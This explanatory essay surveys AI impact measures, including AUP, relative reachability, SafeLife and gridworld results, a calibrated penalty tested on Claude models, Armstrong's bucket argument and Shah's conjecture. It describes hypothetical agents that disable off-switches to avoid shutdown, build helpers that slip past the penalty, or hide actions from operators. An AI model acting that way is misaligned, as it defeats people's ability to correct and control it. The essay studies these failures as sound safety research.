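R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose an agent that does nothing could achieve values of 10 and 4 on two auxiliary goals, and an action would change these to 6 and 4.5. The changes are 4 and 0.5, which total 4.5. Dividing this by 10 + 4 = 14 gives a penalty of about 0.32. If λ is 0.5 and the action earns a task reward of 1, the agent's total is about 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The agent would still choose this action over doing nothing if doing nothing earned 0, but it would prefer an action that earned the same task reward and changed its abilities less.

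The scale is there because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. If the designers multiply every auxiliary reward by 100, the penalty and the scale both grow a hundredfold and the agent behaves the same. (If they multiply only one of them by 100, that goal dominates the sum, so the relative sizes of the goals are still a choice.)

Turner and colleagues penalise the rise from 4 to 4.5, even though a slight improvement seems harmless, because an agent can also increase what it can achieve by avoiding shutdown. Suppose the operators are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goals, so disabling the switch makes it better able to achieve nearly every goal. A measure that counts only losses, like relative reachability in its standard form, would not penalise disabling the switch.

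Comparing attainable values only one step ahead can understate delayed effects. Suppose the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. With γ = 0.996, running forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent disables the switch immediately, its attainable value is 250. If it does nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so its attainable value is 249. The penalty is only 1, even though the choice is between running and not running. To fix this, the agent can use a model of the world to look several steps ahead, assuming that it does nothing after the action in question, and compare attainable values at that later point. By then, an agent that left the switch alone has shut down, so the penalty for disabling it is much larger.

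### Why arbitrary goals might be enough

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues argue that abilities are linked, so an action that affects one goal usually affects many. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken machine hinders the making of every product it could have made. Gains should be linked too, since an agent that acquires a billion dollars becomes better at planting trees, painting bridges blue and nearly anything else. Measuring an agent's effect on a handful of goals that nobody holds might therefore detect an attempt to gain power.

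On this argument, the measure tracks the agent's own power. Harms that leave the agent's abilities alone could go unpenalised. An AI that quietly poisons a hermit may be exactly as capable afterwards as it was before. (The dispute over the bucket of water concerns a harm of this kind.)

For reversible actions there is also a proof. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, consider every possible reward function that gives each state a number between 0 and 1. If the agent can certainly get from one state to another within k steps, and back again within k steps, then the attainable values of the two states differ by at most

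(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

for every one of those functions. With γ = 0.996 and k = 2, that is about 2, while the largest attainable value is 250. Even a goal that rewards the absence of yellow light loses only the few steps it takes to turn the lamp off again. So although agreement among all utility functions is empty when we compare how the future turns out, agreement among all these reward functions about what is attainable can be informative.

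In a gridworld, the agent can put a crate back where it was and be in exactly the same state. In the real world, its battery has run down a little, the clock has moved on and the air has moved, so it can never return to exactly the same state and the bound guarantees nothing. To use the result, designers have to say which differences don't count, which again requires them to choose cells.

Random goals have a similar problem. In their gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues gave every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Such utility functions were useless for comparing exact worlds, but they are better for measuring what remains achievable because the agent would aim for the best state it could reach. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so an agent's expected reward falls from about 0.9 to about 0.8 when its choice of states shrinks from 9 to 4.

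But the effect shrinks as the world gets bigger. Going from a million options to half a million lowers the expected best from 0.999999 to 0.999998. An agent with a million options could also gain a billion more without noticeably raising its expected best, although it might reach a good state sooner. Shutdown would still have a measurable effect, since it leaves no options. Detecting subtler changes in a large world probably requires goals with some structure, such as treating similar states alike, and somebody or something has to supply that structure.

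### Random goals in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five gridworld levels, each with one side effect for the agent to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner on the way to the goal
- bumping into a person who paces back and forth
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person

The agent got a reward of 1 for the task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters subtracted 2 from a performance score hidden from the agent. Each trial used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, with λ at 0.67. The agent learned the attainable values over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000.

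With a perfect model of the world and nine steps of lookahead, AUP got the best possible result on all five levels. An agent without a penalty failed with the crate, the person and the off-switch. Relative reachability failed with the off-switch and the vase. The experimenters also changed one part of AUP at a time. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked the pallet and disabled the off-switch. With an inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. When it counted only losses, it disabled the off-switch. A version without a model of the world also disabled the off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead.

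On the crate level, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that abilities are linked, since otherwise they would have expected to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". The levels suggest a less ambitious explanation, because they had only dozens of states, and a large share of those became unreachable once the crate was in the corner.

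Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it used their stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for those two design choices than for replacing states with goals.

The agent's behavior in these levels also depends heavily on λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing for any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, so their ratio is 1 and the agent's net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. With λ at 0.67 it keeps 0.33, and with λ above 1 it never finishes. The experimenters suggest that designers could lower λ until the agent becomes effective. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that λ, like μ, might then jump in a single step from a value that makes the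 agent do nothing to one that lets it behave unsafely.

### One learned goal in SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a harder test and said that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent can disturb a pattern just by walking past it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), notes that the gridworlds had one immediate side effect per level, while SafeLife has many opportunities for side effects, and chaos unfolds over time.

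SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the agent to learn a separate random reward for each. Turner and colleagues instead let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward, without choosing what it should represent. The agent spent a million steps learning to attain this reward, then 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

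The experimenters measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The task reward ignored green cells. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, AUP did as follows:

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
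| Build grey cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

This was a success for a method with no information about green cells, but it only partly supports the argument from power. A cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks. However, it earned less reward in those tasks, and usually none in the fourth. When the experimenters replaced the learned number with a random combination of pixels, side effects fell by 48% in the fourth task and only slightly in the others. So it seems that the structure the network had learned matters, and that an arbitrary goal is not enough.

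Four or eight goals worked worse than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. If every goal is another way to detect power, adding goals should work at least as well. Part of the reason may be that attainable values were harder to learn with more goals, since a badly learned value produces a meaningless penalty.

### Calibrating the penalty for language models

Those earlier experiments used small agents trained from scratch. Overman and Bayati adapted the penalty to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026). They criticise AUP for requiring the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, offering no principled way to choose λ, and giving no guarantee about how often the agent does harm.

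Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers. An overseer is anything that can give an action a score, such as a smaller language model. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a conservative baseline action. After every step, the method adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here the loss measures how bad the last action was, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η is the step size. Suppose η is 0.1 and α is 10%. A harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions cancel one harmful one, so λ stays level only if about one action in ten is harmful.

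Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight large enough to make the agent choose the baseline action everywhere. The proof works for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary. It assumes that the baseline action is always harmless, that the designers can observe the loss, and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the baseline. If they barely notice a harmful action, λ has to become very large before the agent avoids it, and by then the agent may be avoiding useful actions as well.

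They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, with prompts about harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, the violation rate was 21.5% without a penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%, while the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. With a 5% target, the violation rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5, not far above the 35.0 for always choosing the least harmful action. In a second game, the 10% target cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and reduced the reward by about a quarter. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, so these rates depend on that model's judgement. In a software-engineering test, the experimenters told a stronger agent to misbehave, and weaker overseers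 again kept it near the chosen rates.

A gridworld experiment compared the new method with AUP at a fixed λ. The agent crossed a field of animals whose numbers rose in summer and fell in winter. When both methods harmed animals on about the same share of steps (22.9% for the new method and 22.5% for AUP), the new method earned a reward of 70 and AUP earned 62. In the two sample journeys Overman and Bayati describe in detail, the new method did less harm than AUP in summer (61 versus 88) but more in winter (55 versus 19), and slightly more in total. Each of the eight auxiliary goals rewarded the agent for sparing one of the eight species, so the experiment tests ways of setting λ, not whether arbitrary goals are enough.

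Overman and Bayati say that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. This seriously limits its use for low-impact AI, because a 10% rate of lies might be tolerable in a text adventure, but no comparable rate of wars is tolerable.

### Where human choices entered

| Choice | Gridworlds, Turner and colleagues | SafeLife, Turner and colleagues | MACHIAVELLI, Overman and Bayati |
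|---|---|---|---|
| State representation | A few objects and their positions | Game images compressed to one number | Game text, read by language models |
| Baseline | Doing nothing at each step | Doing nothing at each step | The action with the fewest violations |
| λ | 0.67 by default | Raised from 0.001 to 0.1, with settings tuned on one task | Adjusted to meet a chosen violation rate |
| Task reward | Reaching a goal or rescuing a vase | Building or removing coloured cells | A model's estimate of success in the game |
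| Side effects | One chosen mishap per level | Disturbed green cells | 13 categories of ethical violation |

In the gridworlds and SafeLife, the definition of a side effect was used to score the agents but was not part of the penalty. This is good evidence that a penalty can sometimes protect things without a description of them. But the designers also chose what the worlds contained. The gridworld agent avoided the pacing person because bumping into him removed him permanently, which made every state that included him unreachable. It would have protected a beetle for the same reason if bumping into the beetle removed it permanently.

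In MACHIAVELLI, human judgement shapes the agent's decisions directly, through the overseers' prompts, the loss and the baseline. This makes the method more practical, but it is no longer an attempt to do without human preferences.

### When doing nothing is a bad standard

AUP treats doing nothing as harmless, which is reasonable for a cleaning robot but disastrous for a car on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define without knowing the task. Victoria Krakovna's talk slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question.

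Looking ahead is also a problem if the agent has to assume that it will do nothing after its next action, because it then can't consider a jump together with the landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent will continue with its current policy.

The stepwise baseline removes some good incentives along with the bad ones. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and lookahead, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Flo, summarising the problem for the Alignment Newsletter, describes a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset them. We want the agent to close the door but not to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and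 colleagues think the difference is that opening the door was only a means to the task, while keeping the vase intact was its purpose. A formula that made this distinction would need to include information about the task's purpose.

They also argue that measures of this kind still need some notion of value. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen, and no value of λ corrects that. AUP could handle this case with auxiliary goals that are sensitive to poison, but somebody would have to choose them. Arbitrary goals might not be enough, because poison in a river may barely limit what a machine can achieve.

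### Agents that build helpers

AUP measures what the agent itself can achieve, and Armstrong has pointed out that an agent could exploit this by building another agent. In the earlier example, the two auxiliary goals were worth 10 and 4. If the agent builds a powerful helper that obeys it, it could now attain 100 and 40. The change is 126, which is 9 times the scale, so with λ at 0.5 the agent loses 4.5, far too much for a task worth 1.

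Now suppose the agent builds a helper that pursues the main task and doesn't obey the agent. The helper also restricts the agent just enough that the agent can still attain exactly 10 and 4. The penalty is zero, although the helper is powerful and has no impact penalty of its own.

The helper may be able to match the values of many random goals at once without working out each one. If it keeps the agent's tools, position and opportunities as they would have been, all the values stay roughly the same. The gridworlds couldn't reveal this problem, since an agent there could only move or stand still.

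Designers could count the helper as part of the agent and measure what the two can achieve together, but they would then need a rule that distinguishes a helper from an ordinary machine or from a person the agent has persuaded to help. A defender of AUP could also argue that the loophole is in the formula, not in the idea behind it. On this view, people find an event impactful when it changes their ability to get what they want, and the agent's abilities are only a convenient proxy for theirs. A helper that takes over the world would reduce what people can achieve, so a measure of people's abilities would register that impact.

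### Future tasks and other agents' abilities

Some related methods change which abilities count or whose abilities count. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for staying able to complete tasks it might get later in the same environment. This reward alone gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people, for example by saving the sushi in case a future task needs it. In environments without randomness, they remove that incentive by comparing the agent with a baseline policy. Lindner and colleagues note that somebody still has to specify the possible future tasks.

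Another candidate is empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future. Krakovna and colleagues object that it measures only the amount of control. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment might not change, even though some outcomes had become impossible and others possible.

An impact measure can also protect what another agent is able to attain. Turner and colleagues mention a 2019 method that does this, empathic deep Q-learning. This is closer to what people care about than the AI's own power, and it would make the helper trick harder. But the designers then need a model of what the other agent can do and some idea of its goals. If they use arbitrary goals for people too, the measure gives a person's ability to count blades of grass the same weight as her ability to see her children.

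## Cases that only human preferences seem to decide

### The bucket of water

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, describes a robot that has to reach the far side of a shallow pool. A bucket in front of the robot holds water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through the pool, kicking the bucket in on the way. Armstrong asks whether the robot could undo this.

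The answer depends on what people care about. If they only want a bucketful of water, the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If they care about the salts, restoring them would take a lot of difficult work, and if they care about the exact molecules, nothing will bring the water back. The kick is the same whether the bucket holds ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath a beloved husband took before he died.

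Armstrong uses the bucket to argue that every useful measure of low or irreversible impact contains some human preferences. The argument has five steps:

1. Almost every action is irreversible in the strict sense. Once somebody stirs a pool, its molecules never return to their earlier arrangement.
2. An agent that avoids everything that could be a large, irreversible loss under some utility function can't do anything. A useful agent must therefore take some irreversible actions.
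3. The same irreversible action can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another, and the only relevant difference may be what people care about.
4. A measure that uses no information about human preferences gives the action the same score in both situations.
5. Such a measure must get at least one of the two situations wrong, so a measure that gets both right has to contain some human preferences.

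Turner pointed out in the comments that the robot could walk around the bucket, whatever is in it, and Armstrong agreed that this carries no real risk in this setup. But it fails as a general policy. A robot that avoids the bucket still wades through the pool, which is just as irreversible for anyone who cares about the pool's molecules. If it walks around the pool instead, it flattens grass and moves air. Sometimes the robot also has to kick the bucket, or something like it, to do anything worthwhile. A measure therefore has to determine when the kick is forbidden, allowed or required.

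The argument shows a little less than Armstrong wants, because a measure could get some buckets wrong and still be useful. A robot might waste time detouring around worthless buckets, or destroy a keepsake by kicking a precious one, and still do a lot of work without causing a catastrophe. Step 4 is also questionable, because what people care about affects what they do next. A measure that tracks those effects could score the two buckets differently even if nobody had put preferences into its formula.

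### Mass, energy and predictability

One way to avoid human preferences is to measure significance physically. The simplest version counts how much matter an action moves, but it fails badly in an example from Armstrong (2021), quoted in Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023). An AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will significantly change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. It can estimate the changes, so it can't dismiss them as unpredictable. The Earth has more than ten trillion times the mass of all living people, so human extinction would displace very little mass compared with the orbital shift. If killing everyone helped the AI to correct the orbits, the measure would rate killing everyone as the lower-impact choice.

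Naiff and Goel conclude that designers have to specify what is relevant to humans. The example is a weaker objection to Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of varied facts, because human extinction would change many of them at once. But designers who put a stock exchange on the list and leave out orbits in the distant future have probably used some idea of what matters to people.

Donald Hobson, a commenter under Armstrong's post, tried to do without any such idea. He thinks people judge two things to be more different when the difference will have important consequences later. If somebody is going to tip the bucket into the pool anyway, a small change in the salts makes no noticeable difference. Now suppose the water will go into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts are slightly wrong. Even if this bucket is physically identical to the first, the robot would cause an explosion by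 kicking it over and refilling it from the pool.

Hobson's proposal gives the robot an hour to act and another hour to reverse what it did. It then compares the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, using only descriptions that are good for prediction. The total energy of a solar system is a good description because it narrows the future to a simple range of possibilities and continues to do so. The positions and speeds of the largest bodies are good for a while. A scrambled code computed from every object's position to the nearest nanometre is useless after a second. An action is reversible if the robot could do something in the second hour that would return all the good descriptions to roughly what they would have been without the action.

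Hobson also offers a simpler rule that the robot must not knowably affect large amounts of energy in a predictable direction. This handles a puzzle that Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2021), put to Krakovna. A butterfly that flaps its wings may change all the weather on Earth a year later, which probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately sending a hurricane into a major city should. Filan asked how the two differ, other than that we care about one of them. Under Hobson's rule, a robot may move its arm freely, because it is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one, but it must not make an arm movement that it discovers would reliably produce a hurricane. The rule also forbids hacking into nuclear weapons and building nanobots that would consume the Earth.

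The rule does quite well on large disasters without mentioning human preferences, but it does much worse at ranking those disasters. A hurricane over empty ocean and a hurricane over a city can involve about the same energy, and the shift in planetary orbits is both predictable and enormous. If only foreseeable effects count, an AI might also be allowed to release a poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. This worry appears on Arbital, where it applies to foreseeable-impact measures in general.

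Armstrong replied that people's idea of "similar enough" doesn't follow physical measures such as entropy. The robot can replace the water with purple-tinted alcohol if any liquid will do, but no replacement is acceptable if the water came from the husband's last bath. Hobson said he would be equally unsurprised if something like his sketch worked or if nothing did. The bathwater looks like the harder case for his sketch, since losing it need not move much energy.

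### Allowed consequences

An impact measure can also count effects that people want as impact. If an AI paints all cars pink, the owners will notice, and some will ask what happened to their cars. If an AI cures cancer, people will live longer, hospitals will lose income and the world's population will rise. Some of these changes are large compared with a world in which the AI did nothing, but they are either the purpose of the task or acceptable results of it. Arbital describes Yudkowsky's problem of allowed consequences, which is how to permit these changes without permitting everything.

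An AI that tries to cancel these effects is worse than one that leaves them alone. To reduce its impact penalty, it might obscure people's vision so they can't see that their cars are pink, or kill enough people to bring the death rate back up after the cancer cure.

A stepwise baseline helps without any information about preferences. Once the AI has cured the patients, doing nothing leaves them alive, so killing them counts as a new impact. But the incentive can return when the AI chooses the cure. One drug might give a patient another thirty years, while another destroys the cancer but damages her heart, so that she dies at about the time the cancer would have killed her. The second drug would probably score as lower impact on a measure of how much the world changes.

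As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest that the agent choose a plan for a limited period and compare it with doing nothing throughout that period. The agent would then have a reason to clean up its temporary disturbances but not to reverse changes from long ago. Reversing those could do severe harm, because people have since made decisions based on them. This seems sensible for a robot that has to move furniture to do its job. It doesn't solve the problem of the pink cars, because an AI could start obscuring people's vision within minutes of painting the cars.

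Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would instead permit too much. If the AI paints the cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines, their further spread is also a consequence of the cars having turned pink. People find it acceptable that owners notice the paint and unacceptable that the paint eats bystanders, but a rule that separates the two is value-laden. Designers who need such a rule lose much of the simplicity that made low impact attractive.

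Arbital considers a rule that doesn't mention good or bad: the impact measure could allow the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice the colour, so the measure would allow that, but it wouldn't allow self-replicating machines, which only a few ways lead to. But if the task were to shut down a nuclear power plant, and most ways of doing it would release a little radioactivity, we would want the AI to prevent as much of the release as possible, not to aim for the typical amount.

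If no neutral rule works, the operators could approve a short list of consequences for each task. For the cancer cure, they might allow patients to notice that they feel healthier and more people to be alive and using resources, while the AI minimises all other effects. Such a list contains human preferences, but far fewer than a full value learner would need. The operators would also have to prevent the AI from influencing what they put on the list. According to Arbital, sorting these consequences with a generic measure seems difficult but might still be possible, so the problem doesn't prove that some human preferences are necessary.

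### Turner's reply about power

Turner thought the framing of the bucket example was wrong. In the comments under Armstrong's post, he agreed that it is really hard to look at the world and infer what it would mean for people to be "minimally impacted". But he said attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in what an agent could achieve, is meant to stop the agent from catastrophically taking power away from people, and was never meant to make that inference. If it works, people can still get the agent to do what they want. A spilled bucket leaves people in control, even if it upsets one of them.

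Armstrong pointed out that Turner had used randomly selected utility functions in an example. In the bucket case, a random selection might or might not include functions that depend on the salts or the molecules, so the robot could avoid kicking the bucket unnecessarily or kick it when it shouldn't. Turner replied that the auxiliary goals can refer to what the agent senses, so designers don't have to think about molecules.

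Krakovna called the discussion of molecules a distraction. If the designers use human preferences to choose the auxiliary goals, she said, Turner and Armstrong should agree. If they don't, AUP is not guaranteed to distinguish a bucket somebody treasures from one nobody wants. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner also found it very cogent, but said there was a deeper disagreement about "what we need done".

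*Deducing Impact*, an exercise from Turner's later series of essays, reminds readers that part of impact is particular to agents like them and part is objective. An asteroid on course for the Earth is presumably a big deal for nearly any agent that lives there, whatever it wants, while the lost bathwater is a big deal for one bereaved person. AUP is aimed at objective losses, so the bucket is a good objection to any claim that AUP captures everything people mean by a side effect, but a poor objection to AUP as a safeguard against a takeover. The helper that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged is a better objection to AUP as a safeguard.

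Turner hoped more broadly for a safeguard that could restrain a powerful agent with an imperfect objective "without assuming anything about the objective". *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, a post written partly in response to his essays, quotes this and is quite sceptical. Turner's hope concerns the task designers give the agent, whereas value-agnosticism concerns what people want, though the two are easy to confuse. A penalty could work for every task and still contain a lot of information about human preferences.

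In a separate exchange with Shah, Turner described how preferences could affect AUP without anybody writing them down. An agent that people have switched off can't achieve anything, so AUP penalises actions that make people more likely to switch it off. In the bucket example, if the robot expects its operators to shut it down for kicking over the bathwater but not for kicking over ordinary water, it gets a large penalty for the first and hardly any for the second. The formula and the auxiliary goals are the same in both cases, and the penalties differ because the robot predicts that people will react differently.

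This is a counterexample to step 4, at least where people would find out and could respond. If the robot could kick the bucket unseen and refill it from the pool, it would predict no reaction and receive little penalty. Turner thought an agent would have to be extremely sure it could keep its actions secret. Shah liked the incentive but thought it would capture only part of what people want. For example, an AI that knew people wanted it to stop an asteroid still couldn't do so, because of its impact penalty. Shah also said he would regard AUP as a value learning approach if the effect were strong. Turner answered that AUP needs no value learning input. They may both be right, since the designers needn't supply any preferences but the agent has to predict how people will react.

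### Putting some preferences into the measure

Krakovna didn't think an impact measure had to be value-agnostic, as long as it required less input about human preferences than value learning in general. Armstrong replied that he fully agreed. Krakovna suggested two places to put the information about preferences. If there is a fire at the far end of the pool, the designers can set a low penalty weight so that the robot kicks the bucket on its way to put the fire out. To reflect how much the water matters in its own right, they can give different weights to different states or auxiliary goals.

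An AI could infer some of the weights without asking people, by looking at the state of the world when it starts work, since people have already arranged much of the world as they like it. If somebody has sealed a bucket, labelled it and kept it on a shelf for ten years, the water probably isn't ordinary pool water. The designers would still have to decide how far to trust such clues, and someone would still have to judge that the fire matters more than the bucket.

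Michael Cohen, another commenter, thought AUP might not need information about human preferences to distinguish some of the buckets. If an agent spills water that would be useful for many goals, its attainable value for each of those goals falls by roughly the cost of replacing the water. The penalty should therefore be larger for an expensive salt mixture than for a cheap one, and smaller for a mixture with fewer uses. Cohen was very unsure whether AUP works this way. Even if it does, his argument works better for the industrial water than for the bathwater, because very few goals depend on which molecules are in a bucket.

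He also proposed that an AI could look for features of the world that existing agents like us seem to be optimising in some simple way, and penalise irreversible changes to those features. The AI might notice, for example, that people work hard to control the temperature of their houses. It could learn that indoor temperature matters without learning which temperature is best. This is still information about people, but it is less than a full value learner would need.

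Naiff and Goel give several reasons why learning what people consider impactful might be easier than learning everything they value:

- The measure has to be accurate mainly for low-impact actions. If the designers allow impacts up to 1, it hardly matters whether the measure scores a war at 50 or 5,000, provided that the agent stays away from it.
- Overestimating an impact makes the agent less capable but not more dangerous.
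- The measure can use features that people don't care about directly. Few people value the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect many things they do value, so a measure that protects the moon protects those things too.

All three points seem right, but Armstrong's argument limits the second. If the measure overestimates the impact of enough actions, the robot can't even wade into the pool. The orbit example limits the third, because an irrelevant feature with a huge numerical value can outweigh everything people care about. Extra features are safest when the designers cap how much each one can add to the score.

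Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that an impact measure probably couldn't be both useful and value-agnostic. She credited the point to Shah and wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example. She also wasn't certain that adding preferences to an impact measure would be easier than solving value learning in general. She thought it might still have an advantage, because the part of the reward function that specifies low impact would be separate and might be easier for people to interpret.

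### Shah's three-way conflict

Shah's own version of the claim, in a newsletter of March 2019, was that an impact measure can hardly be objective, safe and useful all at once. "Objective" means that it doesn't depend on human values, "safe" that it prevents every catastrophic outcome, and "useful" that the AI can still do useful things. Any two of these are easy to have together, at least on paper:

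- Objective and safe: suppose the task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. Give every action except doing nothing a penalty of 2. No action can then score above −1, so the agent does nothing.
- Objective and useful: use no penalty at all.
- Safe and useful: penalise whatever a complete and correct account of human values says is catastrophic.

Shah had earlier illustrated the conflict with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He imagined a world where people valued human superiority at games so highly that AlphaGo would be a catastrophe, and asked how a measure could allow AlphaGo in our world without knowing anything about our values.

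Turner replied that a low-impact agent could beat people at Go and still leave them able to win again, for example by switching it off. A single defeat would be an irrecoverable catastrophe only for someone whose goal was never to lose, and he said people don't have goals of this form. Another commenter suggested that people might have a goal of never causing extreme suffering, including in computer simulations. Turner regarded suffering inside simulations as a separate problem. More generally, he doubted that people have such goals, because learning of a single violation in the distant past would then partly ruin the universe for them forever.

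This defence is plausible, but it depends on a claim about what people want. Turner uses that claim to argue that the formula is good enough, not as part of the formula. That argument requires some information about what people value, but much less than a list of everything they value.

Turner also wondered whether Shah's criticism could be falsified. He wanted to see a terrible scenario with a low objective impact, and said he hadn't seen one. Shah couldn't give a clear example, but he suggested testing an AUP agent by asking it to design a robot to care for elderly people. He tentatively claimed that either the agent couldn't do this with low impact, or a plan for some other task could pass the same impact test and cause a catastrophe. One of his reasons was that a design for such a robot might help people build a dangerous AI.

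The three-way conflict is a conjecture, and Shah said he hadn't proved it. He later made the more modest claim that the argument was strong enough that any proposed measure should come with an explanation of why the argument doesn't apply to it. Turner warned that it is often hard to distinguish "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it".

A version of the claim can be proved, but it isn't very interesting. If a measure has to be safe for every set of values people could have had, with no evidence about which set they do have, it can't allow any action. This is the problem with universal agreement again, and Turner's remark about the form of human goals is a reasonable answer to it.

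It is still unknown whether a measure with no preference information could be safe for people as they actually are. One such measure would refute Shah's conjecture if it ruled out every extinction scenario and still let AI do most of what people used it for when he set this test. Success in a few simulated worlds wouldn't be enough, because a capable agent might find a plan that its testers had missed. The failure of one measure wouldn't confirm the conjecture either, since another might succeed. Proving it would require showing that every measure without preference information either allows some plan that would be catastrophic for actual people or forbids nearly everything useful.

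Turner later suggested, with low confidence, that designers might have to "choose two" of three things: large effects, no ontology, and no or very limited assumptions about values. An ontology is a set of concepts for describing the world, such as people, buildings and buckets. He could see how AUP might produce small good effects without an ontology or information about human values. He could also see how an agent with an ontology might have large positive effects and avoid catastrophes without assuming much about human preferences. Such an agent would come close to refuting Shah's conjecture, and would refute it if the agent needed no information about preferences.

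Another participant in that discussion said he would be surprised if this were true, because he couldn't see how to separate acceptable failures from unacceptable ones without inferring human values. Turner replied that people should be more careful about saying that something "requires value-laden information", since framing the problem differently might produce the desired behaviour.

Krakovna pointed out on the AXRP podcast that designers can put human preferences into an impact measure through the representations it uses, as well as through explicit weights. An ontology that contains "drinking water" but not "the water from his last bath" favours some people's concerns over others. Turner's second combination would need very little information about people if an AI could find a good enough ontology just by learning to predict the world. But if people had to correct the ontology whenever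 it left out something they cared about, they would be supplying their preferences through those corrections.

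## Which parts of an oracle can be specified without values

An impact measure has to cover everything an agent might do to the world, while an oracle only has to answer questions. Answering them involves three tasks: prediction, which means working out what is true or what will happen; choosing which truths to tell the person asking and how to word them; and limiting the answer's effects on the world. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong included only some versions of oracles among the designs that need human preferences. Whether a version needs them depends largely on how many of these tasks it has to do itself.

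### Rewarding accuracy

Designers can train an oracle to predict by scoring its forecasts. Suppose they ask about a quantity F that somebody can measure later, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle answers with a number o. A proper scoring rule is a formula whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common one is

S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

For a yes-or-no question, F is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so o is a probability. If there is a 70% chance of rain, a forecast of 70% scores −0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores −0.30 and a forecast of 50% scores −0.25. Exaggerating and hedging both lower the oracle's average score, so it does best by reporting the probability it calculates.

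Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe. Any smooth function g that curves upwards everywhere yields a proper scoring rule:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

where g′(o) is the slope of g at o. If g(o) = o², the rule works out at 2oF − o², which equals −(F − o)² plus F². An oracle can't change the weather by forecasting it, so the extra F² makes no difference and both rules reward the same forecasts. The recipe also covers questions with many possible outcomes. The oracle names one outcome and gives a probability for it. If g is an increasing function, the oracle gets the highest expected score by naming the likeliest outcome and giving its true probability.

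These formulas contain no information about what people want. A correct forecast of a famine gets the same score as a correct forecast of a good harvest. People's interests affect which questions they ask and which ones a system with limited capacity learns to answer well, but they don't affect which answers count as correct.

### Forecasts that affect their subject

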